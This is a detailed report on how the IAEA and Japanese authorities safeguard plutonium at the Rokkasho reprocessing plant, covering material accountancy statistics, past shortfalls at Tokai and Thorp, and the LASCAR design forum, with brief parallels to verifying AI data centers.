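# Unattended Monitoring at Japan's Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant and What It Suggests for AI Data Centers

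## What the Rokkasho plant does and what inspectors must detect

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant, in Aomori Prefecture at the northern end of Japan's main island, is designed to dissolve used fuel from nuclear power stations and recover the plutonium and uranium for new fuel. Because plutonium can also be used in bombs, Japan has agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, check that nobody diverts any of it to weapons. These checks are called safeguards.

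The plant is designed to run around the clock and stop for a full stocktaking about once a year. For most of the process, the material sits behind thick walls and is too radioactive to approach. The IAEA and its Japanese partners therefore relied mainly on unattended systems, which record data with no inspector present. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, count more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems, and they call checking the plant the largest challenge the IAEA had faced.

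AI data centers raise a similar question. A hyperscale AI data center holds tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, that train or run AI models). If governments ever agree to limit what happens at such sites, someone will have to check compliance at a huge, secretive commercial facility that, like Rokkasho, runs continuously. Whether Rokkasho helps with that depends on what its instruments can and can't detect, which in turn depends on what the plant does to the fuel.

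### The path of the fuel

A country can bury its spent fuel as waste or recycle it (Yamaguchi, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, 2026), and Japan insists on recycling. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), which owns and operates the Rokkasho plant, built it to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. That much fuel contains about 8 tonnes of plutonium, or roughly 1 percent, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019). JNFL has so far run the plant on spent fuel only in tests, and its completion has been repeatedly delayed (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026).

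*Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (2007) gives the fullest short description of the process. Durst, Therios and colleagues at seven American national laboratories wrote it, and several of them had been engineers on the IAEA's Rokkasho project.

Fuel arrives as assemblies, which are bundles of long metal tubes packed with uranium oxide pellets. They go into a storage pond that holds 3,000 tonnes, enough to keep the plant running for almost four years. JNFL's license covers only fuel from light water reactors, the ordinary commercial kind, and the fuel must cool for at least a year so that less radioactive gas escapes during processing.

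An assembly moves from the pond into a shielded cell, where a machine shears it into short pieces. The pieces drop into a rotating dissolver full of hot nitric acid, which dissolves the fuel but not the metal tubing. The tubing leaves as solid waste, called hulls, with traces of plutonium still on it. A centrifuge removes particles from the liquid, which then flows into the input accountancy tank.

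JNFL measures the volume of each batch in this tank and takes samples to find out how much plutonium and uranium the liquid contains. The tank matters a great deal to inspectors because, as Ehinger and Johnson point out, this is the first high-accuracy measurement of the material anywhere in the plant. Until then, the figure for the fuel's plutonium content comes from the reactor operator's calculations.

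The next step is solvent extraction, in which the acid solution flows in one direction and an organic solvent, 30 percent tributyl phosphate, flows in the other. Uranium and plutonium move into the solvent, while the fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms, stay in the acid. A second liquid then strips the two metals from the solvent, and repeated cycles separate the plutonium from the uranium. This process, called PUREX, has been the standard reprocessing method since the 1950s. Evaporators concentrate the two purified solutions, and the plutonium solution passes through an output accountancy tank, where JNFL again measures volume and takes a sample.

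Rokkasho mixes the plutonium solution with some of the uranium solution and heats the mixture to make a mixed-oxide (MOX) powder, nominally half plutonium, rather than a pure plutonium powder. The plant stores containers of this powder in a vault for later use at a fuel factory that JNFL is building nearby. Most of the uranium isn't needed for the mixture, so the plant converts it to uranium oxide and stores it separately.

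The remaining units handle waste. One melts the fission products into glass, others concentrate the weaker liquids, and others scrub the gases before they go up a stack 100 meters tall. Inspectors have to watch these units because plutonium can also leave the plant in the waste. Some is genuinely lost this way, and a dishonest operator could send out more and call it waste.

The plutonium becomes much more concentrated as it moves through the plant. In the pond, 8 kg of plutonium is spread through about 800 kg of spent fuel, which takes cranes and heavy shielding to move. In the product vault, the same 8 kg is in less than 20 kg of powder.

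### Counting and measuring

At an ordinary power reactor, the plutonium stays inside the fuel assemblies. The IAEA's 2019 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* classes such a reactor as an item facility, where the nuclear material comes in separate objects that nobody is supposed to open. An inspector can count the assemblies, read their identification numbers and put seals on whatever encloses them. If the books list 200 assemblies and the inspector finds 199, the inspector can tell that one is missing without estimating measurement error, and can go through the records to find out what happened.

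Once Rokkasho's shears have cut up the fuel and it has been dissolved, it can no longer be identified by a number. The plant can split the liquid, combine it with other batches or change its chemical form, so the only way to know how much plutonium a tank holds is to measure it. This makes Rokkasho a bulk-handling plant. Every figure in its books has a measurement error, which grows in kilograms as the plant processes more material.

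The IAEA classifies the cheating it looks for by how much material is missing. An empty container standing in for a full one is a gross defect, and an assembly with some of its rods missing is a partial defect. In a bias defect, only a small fraction of the material is gone, for example because somebody repeatedly draws a very small amount from a flowing stream. Counting, backed by a simple radiation reading, will usually expose an empty container, but it can't expose repeated small thefts from a pipe, which can fall within the ordinary measurement error.

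In practice, Rokkasho combines both types. The pond is effectively an item facility, because the fuel assemblies there are still whole. The tanks and pipes in the middle of the plant hold material in bulk. At the end of the process, the powder goes into containers, which inspectors can count as items again, but only after someone has determined how much plutonium each one holds.

### What inspectors have to detect

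Durst and colleagues give the objective as detecting the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within one month. Diversion means taking material that a state has declared to be for peaceful use and using it for something else. This is harder to detect than burglary because the suspect is the state itself, perhaps with the help of the operator, who also writes the plant's records.

The IAEA calls this 8 kg a significant quantity, which its Safeguards Glossary defines as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be excluded. The figure allows for losses during manufacture, so it isn't the same as a critical mass. At full capacity Rokkasho would separate about 1,000 significant quantities a year, or an average of one every nine hours.

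The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within one month, which it calls the timeliness goal. This is why inspectors at Rokkasho check the plutonium in the process every month instead of waiting for the yearly shutdown. In setting such goals, the IAEA starts from conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. It estimates one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and one to three weeks for plutonium nitrate solution, plutonium oxide or MOX powder. The extraction stage at Rokkasho therefore shortens the estimated conversion time from months to weeks.

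These estimates assume that the state has already built everything else it needs and has rehearsed with substitute materials. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Even so, the one-month detection goal is slightly longer than three weeks, so a safeguards system that just met it could still raise the alarm after the metal parts existed. The system can't physically stop anyone, but it offers a good chance of early exposure, which may be enough to deter a government.

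A state could take the 8 kg at once, which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, or in many small portions over a year, which it calls protracted diversion. Inspectors use the monthly checks to detect abrupt diversion and the yearly balance to detect protracted diversion. In either case, the state would try to hide the diversion. The methods the IAEA lists include understating how much material came in, overstating how much left as waste, replacing real items with dummies, borrowing material from another site during inspections, and tampering with the cameras.

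Besides diverting material, an operator could misuse the plant by running undeclared spent fuel through it. All the declared material would still be present, so the accounts would balance. The operator could also separate some other useful element. Neptunium is the main candidate at Rokkasho, and inspectors check the chemical process there to confirm that it isn't being separated.

Inspectors work from the operator declaration, JNFL's own statement of what material it has and what it is doing with it. For example, JNFL declares how much plutonium a batch in the input tank contains, and inspectors then have their own sample of that batch analyzed and compare the results. Testing a specific claim is far easier than working out what is in the plant without a declaration.

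Repeating every test indefinitely would be impractical, so the system relies on continuity of knowledge, meaning unbroken evidence that something already verified hasn't changed since. At the pond, for example, detectors confirm that an arriving assembly is spent fuel. Twelve cameras above the water and radiation monitors on the passages then show whether anyone has moved it. As long as their record has no gaps, nobody needs to measure the assembly again.

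The tools that supply this evidence are called containment and surveillance. Containment is any structure that makes it hard to reach the material unnoticed, such as the walls of a process cell. Seals on the openings show whether somebody has been through. Surveillance is watching by camera or radiation detector. At Rokkasho, six underwater cameras in the unloading bays let inspectors see that the casks that bring in the fuel leave empty. None of these devices can measure how much plutonium is in a tank. They help keep an earlier measurement valid, but they do not correct it if it was wrong.

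### Who does the checking, and under what law

Four organizations share the work. JNFL keeps the accounts of nuclear material, because Japanese law requires anyone who handles such material to keep accounts, submit reports and accept inspections. The Japan Safeguards Office, the government's safeguards authority, oversees JNFL. It has been part of the Nuclear Regulation Authority since the Authority took over safeguards in April 2013. The office collects the operators' reports, coordinates the inspections and has a branch at Rokkasho.

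The Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), a mostly government-funded foundation established in 1972, does much of the daily work. It had about 160 staff when the Nuclear Regulation Authority wrote its summary. It carries out most of Japan's own inspections and processes the paperwork. JNFL sends each report to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which passes it to the NMCC. The NMCC compares the report with earlier ones and with those of other facilities, asks JNFL about anything odd, and puts the report into the required format. The Nuclear Regulation Authority then sends it to the IAEA through the foreign ministry.

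The IAEA is the fourth party, and the only one that answers to other countries. Its inspectors work alongside the Japanese inspectors, often at the same time. According to NMCC, the two inspectorates jointly use detectors, cameras and seals, and each analyzes samples independently in the on-site laboratory at Rokkasho to reach its own conclusions. They also meet with the Japan Safeguards Office at the plant every day. Working this closely saves money and effort, but it is a little awkward because the IAEA is there to test a promise made by the Japanese government, which the Japanese inspectors work for.

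The promise comes from Article III of the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Japan joined the treaty in 1976, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA (INFCIRC/255) took effect in 1977. The agreement was in force long before construction began at Rokkasho, so it covered the plant automatically, and inspectors didn't have to rely on JNFL's goodwill or a treaty written for one site. Comprehensive agreements also require the IAEA to protect proprietary information. Without that protection, a company with trade secrets would have good reason to resist inspection. In 1999 Japan added a protocol that gives inspectors wider access and requires Japan to declare more than its nuclear material.

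By contrast, the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognizes, including the United States and China, have only voluntary offer agreements. The United States, for example, had chosen to list more than 280 facilities as eligible for inspection by the time Durst and colleagues wrote. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and neither has ever accepted for its nuclear industry the kind of obligation that requires Japan to let inspectors into Rokkasho.

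## Why measuring plutonium in and out is not enough

The most obvious way to find out whether plutonium has left Rokkasho is to take stock. JNFL adds the plutonium that came in during some period to what the plant held at the start, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what it finds at the end. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + inputs − outputs − closing inventory

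Suppose the process area starts a month with 300 kg of plutonium, takes in 1,200 kg and sends out 1,150 kg as product and waste. It should then hold 350 kg. If JNFL finds only 340 kg, the MUF is 10 kg, which is more than one significant quantity (8 kg).

Those 10 kg could be on their way to a weapons program or stuck inside a pipe, or they may never have existed because somebody measured the input slightly too high. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, lists all three possibilities and warns that statistics can't settle the matter with certainty. Even a plant that diverts nothing almost never gets a MUF of exactly zero. Sometimes the figure is negative, meaning the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

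Inspectors therefore must compare the MUF with the error they expect in it. The Joint Research Centre's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) describes this comparison as the keystone of nuclear material accountancy.

### How large a loss would stand out

Measurement errors can be random or systematic. Random errors vary from one measurement to the next. Some are high and some are low, so over many batches they largely cancel. Systematic errors stay the same, so they add up. If a badly calibrated tank gauge reads 0.5 percent high, every batch that passes through the tank looks 0.5 percent too big, and measuring more batches doesn't reduce that percentage.

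At full capacity, Rokkasho would process about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the yearly balance has an uncertainty of 1 percent, the MUF has a standard deviation of 80 kg. Even if nobody has taken any plutonium, the MUF would then be more than 80 kg from zero in about one year out of three.

Inspectors then have to decide how large a MUF should trigger an alarm. If they set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg, a plant where no plutonium has been diverted will exceed it by chance in one year out of 20, a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

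A state that took exactly 132 kg would have an even chance of escaping detection, because measurement error would push the MUF below the threshold as often as above it. For the alarm to go off 95 percent of the time, the state would have to take a further 1.645 standard deviations, bringing the total to 3.29 standard deviations, or about 263 kg (33 significant quantities).

If a state took one significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, over the year, the probability of an alarm would be about 6 percent, compared with 5 percent if it took nothing. To detect 8 kg with 95 percent probability, the yearly balance would need an uncertainty of about 0.03 percent, more than 30 times smaller than 1 percent. Anyone trying to balance the computation in an AI data center would have the same problem.

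Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at MIT, published this argument in 1990 in a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) recounts and updates it. Miller's figure for Rokkasho was 246 kg, which implies a slightly lower throughput of about 7,500 kg a year.

Miller's 1 percent was the IAEA's own expected uncertainty for closing a balance at a reprocessing plant, and according to Lyman the IAEA still used that value in 2001. The 2022 target values don't directly replace it, because they apply to individual measurements and not to the balance of a whole plant. Some material is much harder to measure, such as plutonium scrap, for which the IAEA's accepted uncertainty was 4 percent. In 2007, Durst and colleagues still listed a need to develop instruments that could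 measure plutonium in process solutions to 1 percent without anyone drawing a sample.

### Closing the balance more often

One way to reduce the error is to include less plutonium in each balance. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator does this by closing a balance every few days or weeks while the plant keeps running. If Rokkasho operates 200 days a year, it processes 40 kg of plutonium per operating day. The following figures apply the same 1 percent to periods of different lengths and ignore errors in measuring the inventory.

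| Period | Plutonium processed | Standard deviation | Loss detectable with 95% probability | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year (200 operating days) | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |
| 30 operating days | 1,200 kg | 12 kg | about 40 kg | 5 |
| 10 operating days | 400 kg | 4 kg | about 13 kg | 1.6 |

For abrupt diversion, this is a dramatic improvement. Miller calculated that weekly balances could bring the detectable loss down to about one significant quantity.

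The figures for short periods are optimistic, though, because random errors have less chance to cancel over 10 days than over a year. A plant that achieves 1 percent for the year may do worse in any given 10-day period.

Errors in measuring the inventory also limit what can be detected. Suppose the process area holds 400 kg of plutonium, and JNFL can measure it to 1 percent at the start and end of the period. Each measurement adds as much error as the 10-day flow does. If the errors are independent, the smallest detectable loss rises from 13 kg to about 23 kg. Shortening the period further reduces the flow error but not the inventory error.

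False alarms also add up. Twenty balances a year, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, would produce one false alarm on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the year at 5 percent, inspectors would have to raise the threshold to about 2.8 standard deviations. Even without inventory error, the detectable loss over 10 days would then be about 18 kg.

Frequent balances do much less against a patient state. If it spreads the theft of 8 kg evenly over the year, it takes 0.4 kg in each 10-day period, a tenth of the standard deviation. No single balance would reveal this, so inspectors would have to add the balances together, and the outcome would depend on the kind of error:

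- If the errors are purely random, the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of balances. For 20 balances it is about 18 kg, and the detectable loss is 59 kg.
- If the errors are purely systematic, they all point the same way and add directly. The standard deviation returns to 80 kg and the detectable loss to 263 kg.
- If the two kinds contribute equally to each balance, at about 0.7 percent each, the detectable loss is about 190 kg.

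So even when half the problem is random, nearly three-quarters of the original difficulty remains. Dividing the year into shorter periods can't make the yearly total more accurate, because the closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next. When inspectors add the 20 balances, the inventories in between cancel, leaving the yearly balance they would have had anyway. Near-real-time accountancy can still reveal a sudden loss sooner.

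### The ten-day check at Rokkasho

Inspectors at Rokkasho verify the plutonium in the process about every 10 days. Ehinger and Johnson explain that the plant's automatic sampling system can draw from only a few tanks at once, so a single monthly check could not yield enough random samples for a statistically adequate test. Inspectors therefore check more often and take fewer samples each time.

For each check, JNFL must state how much plutonium is in each location at a declared cutoff time. The liquid keeps moving, so JNFL and the inspectors choose a time when most of the plutonium is in tanks they can measure. JNFL's accounting system has to produce the figures almost immediately, partly from the instruments that control the process. Nobody can sample every tank at the cutoff time, so inspectors also need the continuous tank data to relate later samples to that time.

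Some of the plutonium is in process equipment rather than in tanks where it can be measured. Rokkasho carries out part of its solvent extraction in pulsed columns, tall vessels in which pulses keep the acid and solvent mixed. The amount of plutonium in a column depends on how the column is running, and nobody can empty it every 10 days to measure the plutonium. The plutonium evaporator poses the same problem because liquid enters and leaves it continuously.

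JNFL built scale models of the extraction system and the evaporator, and used them to develop and test formulas for estimating the contents. Despite this serious effort, part of every balance is still a figure calculated by the company under inspection. The IAEA's 2019 design guide recommends checking such formulas from time to time by cleaning out the equipment and measuring what comes out. It adds that doing this for every interim check generally costs too much, and that a process upset can leave material in unexpected places.

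Before the yearly stocktaking, an operator can run the process without new feed to flush out as much plutonium as possible. The plutonium left in the equipment, called hold-up, can become a large problem at plants that handle powder. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, powder stuck to the insides of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle it. By 1994 the factory's material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg.

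According to Lyman, the operator had an instrument that could measure the powder in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or 10 kg on a hold-up of that size. Even if all 69 kg was in the gloveboxes, the measurement was too imprecise to rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, but the operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

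Lyman's paper also discusses Thorp, a British reprocessing plant. In 2001, its operator and European inspectors described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. A pipe feeding one of the plant's accountancy tanks later began to leak. The safeguards department gave the first sign of trouble, but only after the pipe had been leaking for eight months. By the time the operator found the leak in 2005, about 83 cubic meters of dissolved fuel containing some 190 kg of plutonium had escaped into the cell.

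Lyman takes this as a reason to doubt near-real-time accountancy. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plutonium escaped before it reached the tank where the measured balance starts. But it shows that 24 significant quantities can go missing at a modern plant for most of a year without a safeguards alarm, which is hard to reconcile with a goal of detecting the loss of one within a month.

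### The shortfall at Tokai

Japan's older and smaller reprocessing plant, also at Tokai, had a similar problem at the start of the process. In January 2003 the science ministry disclosed that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). That was nominally enough for 25 bombs. Dawn reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg in that time, so the shortfall was nearly 3 percent of the expected amount.

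Two months later the ministry cut the figure to 59 kg. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) attributes the original figure to a computational error but omits most of the explanation. MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), the science ministry's report on accounting at Tokai, gives the detailed explanation.

The 206 kg was the difference between two estimates of the same fuel. Reactor operators had calculated how much plutonium their spent fuel contained, and the Tokai plant had measured how much arrived in its input tank after dissolving it. Specialists call this a shipper-receiver difference. It isn't MUF, which covers only what happens after the input measurement, although the two are easy to confuse. A working group from the government, the IAEA and the plant's operator traced 147 kg of it:

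- 106 kg had gone into the high-level waste without passing through the input tank. Some of the fuel hadn't fully dissolved, filters caught the residue, and the liquid used to wash the filters carried it straight to the waste tanks.
- 29 kg had disappeared through radioactive decay between the reactor and the input tank. The plant's accounts had made no allowance for this before 1994.
- 12 kg had stayed on the hulls, the leftover tubing. The operator estimated this with a neutron instrument that it had developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

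The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9 percent of all the plutonium the plant had processed. The ministry considered this reasonable given the errors in the measurements and reactor calculations, and the IAEA confirmed the corrected figures.

The explanation for the 106 kg is fairly convincing, because people found most of that plutonium when they analyzed the waste tanks. But Lyman asks how the working group got such precise numbers when plutonium in hulls and waste is so hard to measure. The unexplained 59 kg is a bigger problem. It may well be ordinary error, but an error that size could hide the loss of seven significant quantities, and the accounts alone can't show that nobody took them.

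The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. The ministry's report reaches the same conclusion from other safeguards, including cameras, seals, inspections and checks of the plant's design.

The discrepancy also took a long time to resolve. The IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. By 1998 the IAEA had told the Japanese authorities that its results differed from the operator's declarations. Public disclosure came five years later, and the ministry conceded that the correction should have been faster.

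Even then, outsiders could learn little about the MUF. The government's plutonium figures for 2004 were the first to itemize gains and losses inside each plant, and they recorded a decrease of 4 kg at the Tokai reprocessing plant. *Data*, from CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group that follows nuclear policy, points out that the 4 kg combined MUF with ordinary transfers to waste, so nobody could tell from it how much plutonium was unaccounted for.

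### The dispute over the detection goal

The IAEA used to openly acknowledge the gap between its goal of detecting 8 kg and what its instruments could detect. It had a second, looser standard, called the accountancy verification goal, based on what measurements at a given plant could realistically achieve. It calculated this standard as in the worked example, by multiplying 3.29 by the uncertainty and the throughput. The IAEA's revised inspection criteria of 1991 and its 2001 glossary no longer included the standard.

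Some people saw the change as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspects that it hid an embarrassing number. He adds that no paper he had seen on safeguards at Rokkasho claimed the plant could meet the 8 kg goal.

Miller thought the IAEA should judge its safeguards by whether they met its detection goals. Otherwise, he believed, the international system would lose credibility, and national authorities would have less reason to keep accounts strict enough to deter theft by plant insiders.

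In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment similarly found that conventional accountancy appeared unable to assure detection of the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year at any plant processing much more than about 100 tonnes of spent fuel annually. Rokkasho's capacity is eight times that. Near-real-time accountancy might help, but the IAEA hadn't shown that it worked on such a scale. Judson's background report for the same project, *Needs and obstacles in the international safeguards of large nuclear fuel reprocessing*, identified 30 or more such needs and obstacles.

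The environmental group Greenpeace, which opposed the Rokkasho plant, went further in *Planning for failure* (2004), arguing that the plant's safeguards would be unable to detect the diversion of large quantities of plutonium each year. The statistics of MUF alone can't support that claim, because it concerns the whole safeguards system.

People who worked on the system don't dispute the statistics. Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone had always recognized that the available measurements weren't sensitive or reliable enough to detect statistically the diversion of one significant quantity from a commercial-scale plant. Durst and colleagues agree that accountancy alone can't meet the objective. They say it was never supposed to. The IAEA's 2022 glossary describes accountancy as a measure of fundamental importance, complemented by containment, surveillance and monitoring. At Rokkasho, the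 additional measures are meant to give assurance that JNFL is running the plant as declared.

This is a good reply to Greenpeace. In the worked example, a state would have to take 263 kg before the yearly balance alone would probably reveal the loss. To remove even 8 kg, someone would also have to get the plutonium out of a shielded building past cameras and radiation detectors, and keep the tank readings consistent with JNFL's declarations. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly warned that judging safeguards only by measurement precision underestimates them.

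It is a weaker reply to Miller, who wanted to know whether the system meets a stated goal. Anyone can calculate the detection probability of accountancy from a few assumptions. The Office of Technology Assessment found the contribution of the other measures very difficult to quantify, so nobody can add them to the 6 percent and show that the total reaches 95 percent. The Office concluded that if the IAEA couldn't show that those measures were reliable, the IAEA would have to admit that it couldn't safeguard a large plant to the standard it applied at smaller ones.

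Lyman would also accept more false alarms in exchange for better detection, much as airline passengers put up with unnecessary searches. This would improve accountancy only modestly. If inspectors tolerated a false alarm in one year out of five instead of one out of 20, the detectable loss at Rokkasho would fall from 263 kg to about 199 kg. Each false alarm could also lead to a costly investigation and put a government under suspicion of secretly making bombs.

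Better measurements and more intrusive inspections would do more. NPPP (2014), from a nonproliferation project at the University of Texas at Austin, says experts had discussed them for decades without seeing them adopted. It attributes this to the nuclear industry's opposition to intrusive inspections, governments' concerns about sovereignty, and cost.

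## How the safeguards were designed: earlier plants and the LASCAR forum

When the IAEA began planning for Rokkasho in 1987, it had no model to copy. The largest reprocessing plant it inspected continuously, at Tokai, could process about 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year, an eighth of Rokkasho's planned capacity. Much of what the IAEA knew came from problems at Tokai and two other plants.

### West Valley, Karlsruhe and Tokai

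IAEA inspectors first visited a working reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York State. The United States had invited them to follow fuel for two reactors from the factory to the reprocessing plant. They stayed nearby during the two processing runs and came in for the important measurements. According to Ehinger and Johnson, they mostly watched the operator's staff take readings and wrote down their own readings from the same instruments. A faulty or rigged gauge would have given the inspectors the same wrong reading as the operator's staff.

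The plant's commercial customers were more demanding because their contracts guaranteed how much material the plant would recover. Electricity companies sent agents to witness measurements, and over the years these agents began sending diluted samples to their own laboratories. The IAEA later adopted the same practice.

The plant at Karlsruhe in Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990, was small, processing about 30 tonnes of fuel a year and producing about 300 kg of plutonium. But it ran continuously, so inspectors had to be on duty or on call around the clock. Strip-chart recorders tracked activity in the tanks by drawing lines on moving rolls of paper, and inspectors copied down the events in 25 selected tanks by hand. This was the first attempt at solution monitoring, the continuous recording of tank data to check that liquid moves as declared.

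The operator owned the recorders, and the IAEA had no proof that their data were genuine. But to fake a transfer between tanks, the operator would have had to alter several charts consistently. Inspectors used the records a number of times to resolve discrepancies. Ehinger and Johnson consider Karlsruhe easier to follow than newer plants, because an inspector could see the state of the process at a glance instead of searching a database.

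Inspectors at Karlsruhe also found that the operator was filtering samples before analyzing them, so particles of undissolved fuel were left out of the accounts. Undissolved fuel later proved to be a major cause of the Tokai shortfall.

The IAEA learned at Tokai how hard it is to add safeguards to a finished plant. In the 1970s, it was entitled to design information on a new plant only six months before the plant opened, after construction had finished. To help the IAEA, the United States convened a series of trials at Tokai called TASTEX. They ran from 1978 to 1981 and covered 13 research topics, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. Several of the ideas later became central at Rokkasho, including solution monitoring, near-real-time accountancy and electronic pressure gauges that measured tank volumes far more accurately than water-filled ones.

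Putting the ideas into routine use took much longer. Researchers began studying near-real-time accountancy at Tokai in 1978, but it didn't come into use there until 1991. In 1987, the IAEA started a 28-item improvement plan for the plant, which it consolidated into 11 tasks in 1995. By then it was clear that inspectors hadn't understood the plant well enough, that the IAEA had had almost no say in the design, and that the early additions had been unusable or inadequate. The original tank instruments couldn't send data to a computer, so new ones had to be installed. Running data cables through the finished building was nearly impossible. A sampling system that worked without an inspector present would have been too intrusive and expensive to add.

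The IAEA almost gained experience with a much larger plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. The United States built it in the late 1970s to process 5 tonnes a day for 200 to 250 days a year, which would have made it bigger than Rokkasho. American laboratories tested safeguards instruments there, but a presidential directive suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977, and Barnwell closed in 1983.

### The LASCAR forum

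Shirley Johnson, Ehinger's co-author, who worked at the IAEA for 25 years, recalls in an interview with Cohen in *Safeguards for Reprocessing* that Japan and the rest of the world knew the IAEA had never safeguarded anything like Rokkasho. The task was politically sensitive because it involved tons of separated plutonium in a country without nuclear weapons. Staffing was also a problem, because the IAEA had only about 200 inspectors and inspection assistants in total, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that Rokkasho and Thorp would each need roughly 45 inspectors.

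In 1987, Japan offered the IAEA extra money to study the problem. This led to a forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing Plant Safeguards). It first met in Tokyo in October 1988 and finished in May 1992, after 19 sessions, according to Kurihara's *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum*. More than 50 experts took part, from France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. Johnson also remembers Australia taking part, but the membership lists from the time don't include it.

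Senior officials met once a year to set the general direction, and working groups met twice a year to carry out the studies, according to *Safeguards in the chemical separation area of a reprocessing plant* (1991), a paper from British Nuclear Fuels, the company behind Thorp. Britain chaired the working group on chemical separation, which covered everything between the input measurement and the final product measurements. This part of a plant contains much of the material that is hardest to measure.

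*A Progress Report on LASCAR* (Jennekens and Someya, 1990) shows that plant operators were full participants. Britain typically sent one official and two people from industry, according to Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament. A minister said the Foreign Office had sent nobody to the first meeting and committed no resources (Hansard, 1988). The energy department sent one official, at a cost of about £2,900 (Hansard, 1989).

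The forum made recommendations in seven areas, most of which addressed problems that inspectors already knew from the older plants:

1. Design information. At Tokai, the IAEA had seen the design too late to influence it. The forum recommended that operators and governments submit designs early, so that the IAEA could discuss its needs and plan its resources, and that inspectors keep checking the design throughout the plant's life.
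2. Accountancy. A yearly balance can't meet a one-month detection goal. The forum recommended near-real-time accountancy, more accurate measurements, and unattended instruments that monitor the process while it runs.
3. Containment and surveillance. To spare inspectors from measuring stored material again and again, the forum wanted independent cameras and seals wherever possible. For material that is difficult to reach, it recommended two systems, such as cameras and radiation detectors.
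4. Authentication. The IAEA had neither the money nor the space to duplicate every instrument. The forum preferred independent equipment but accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to use the operator's, provided they could be sure the data were genuine.
5. Data collection. Nobody could copy Rokkasho's data by hand, as inspectors had done at Karlsruhe. The forum recommended a computer network to collect and evaluate the data, with access for inspectors to the operator's accounting system.
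6. An on-site laboratory. Preparing samples, shipping them to the IAEA's laboratory in Austria and analyzing them could take up to three months, far too long for a one-month goal. The forum recommended that inspectors have a laboratory at the plant.
7. Research and development. Some of the techniques still needed work. The forum asked the IAEA, the state and the operator to work out what research they needed, which is the vaguest of its recommendations.

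### Could large plants be safeguarded?

According to Kurihara's summary, the forum's main conclusion was that a wide range of techniques was available for effective safeguards at the large commercial plants expected in the 1990s. MEXT reports a stronger conclusion, that existing techniques would be enough to achieve the goals of international safeguards if they were selected and combined to suit each plant.

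These are different claims. In a 2006 paper for the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, JNFL conceded that accountancy couldn't detect the diversion of a significant quantity, even with the latest instruments. The stronger claim therefore rests on the other safeguards, whose contribution is hard to quantify.

In *Safeguarding reprocessing plants* (1993), Shea and other IAEA specialists expected that the new large plants would take extensive effort to safeguard effectively and efficiently. The Office of Technology Assessment cites their finding that systematic errors in measuring solutions were still about 10 times larger than the target values. The Office considered the techniques LASCAR had studied an improvement, but in 1995 it still called safeguards at such large plants unproven.

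The forum was also unlikely to conclude that large plants could not be safeguarded. Its job was to help the IAEA develop safeguards for them, on the assumption that countries would build them. According to the British Nuclear Fuels paper, its members were states that operated large plants, intended to, or were developing safeguards techniques for them. France and Britain had large plants running or under construction, and Japan was about to build Rokkasho to a French design. A negative conclusion would have been a serious problem for all three. Kurihara worked for the company that ran Tokai.

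The United States is a partial exception, because it had already given up commercial reprocessing. The two inspectorates had no plants to defend either, although the IAEA had its reputation to protect. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the IAEA had still not considered by 1995 that it might be unable to safeguard a plant like Rokkasho.

The participants came from governments, laboratories and industry, and every member state had some connection to reprocessing. Miller published his critical calculation in 1990, while the forum was still meeting. Outsiders had little information about the forum's work, because the only document LASCAR made public was a booklet, the IAEA's *Report of the Lascar Forum* (1992).

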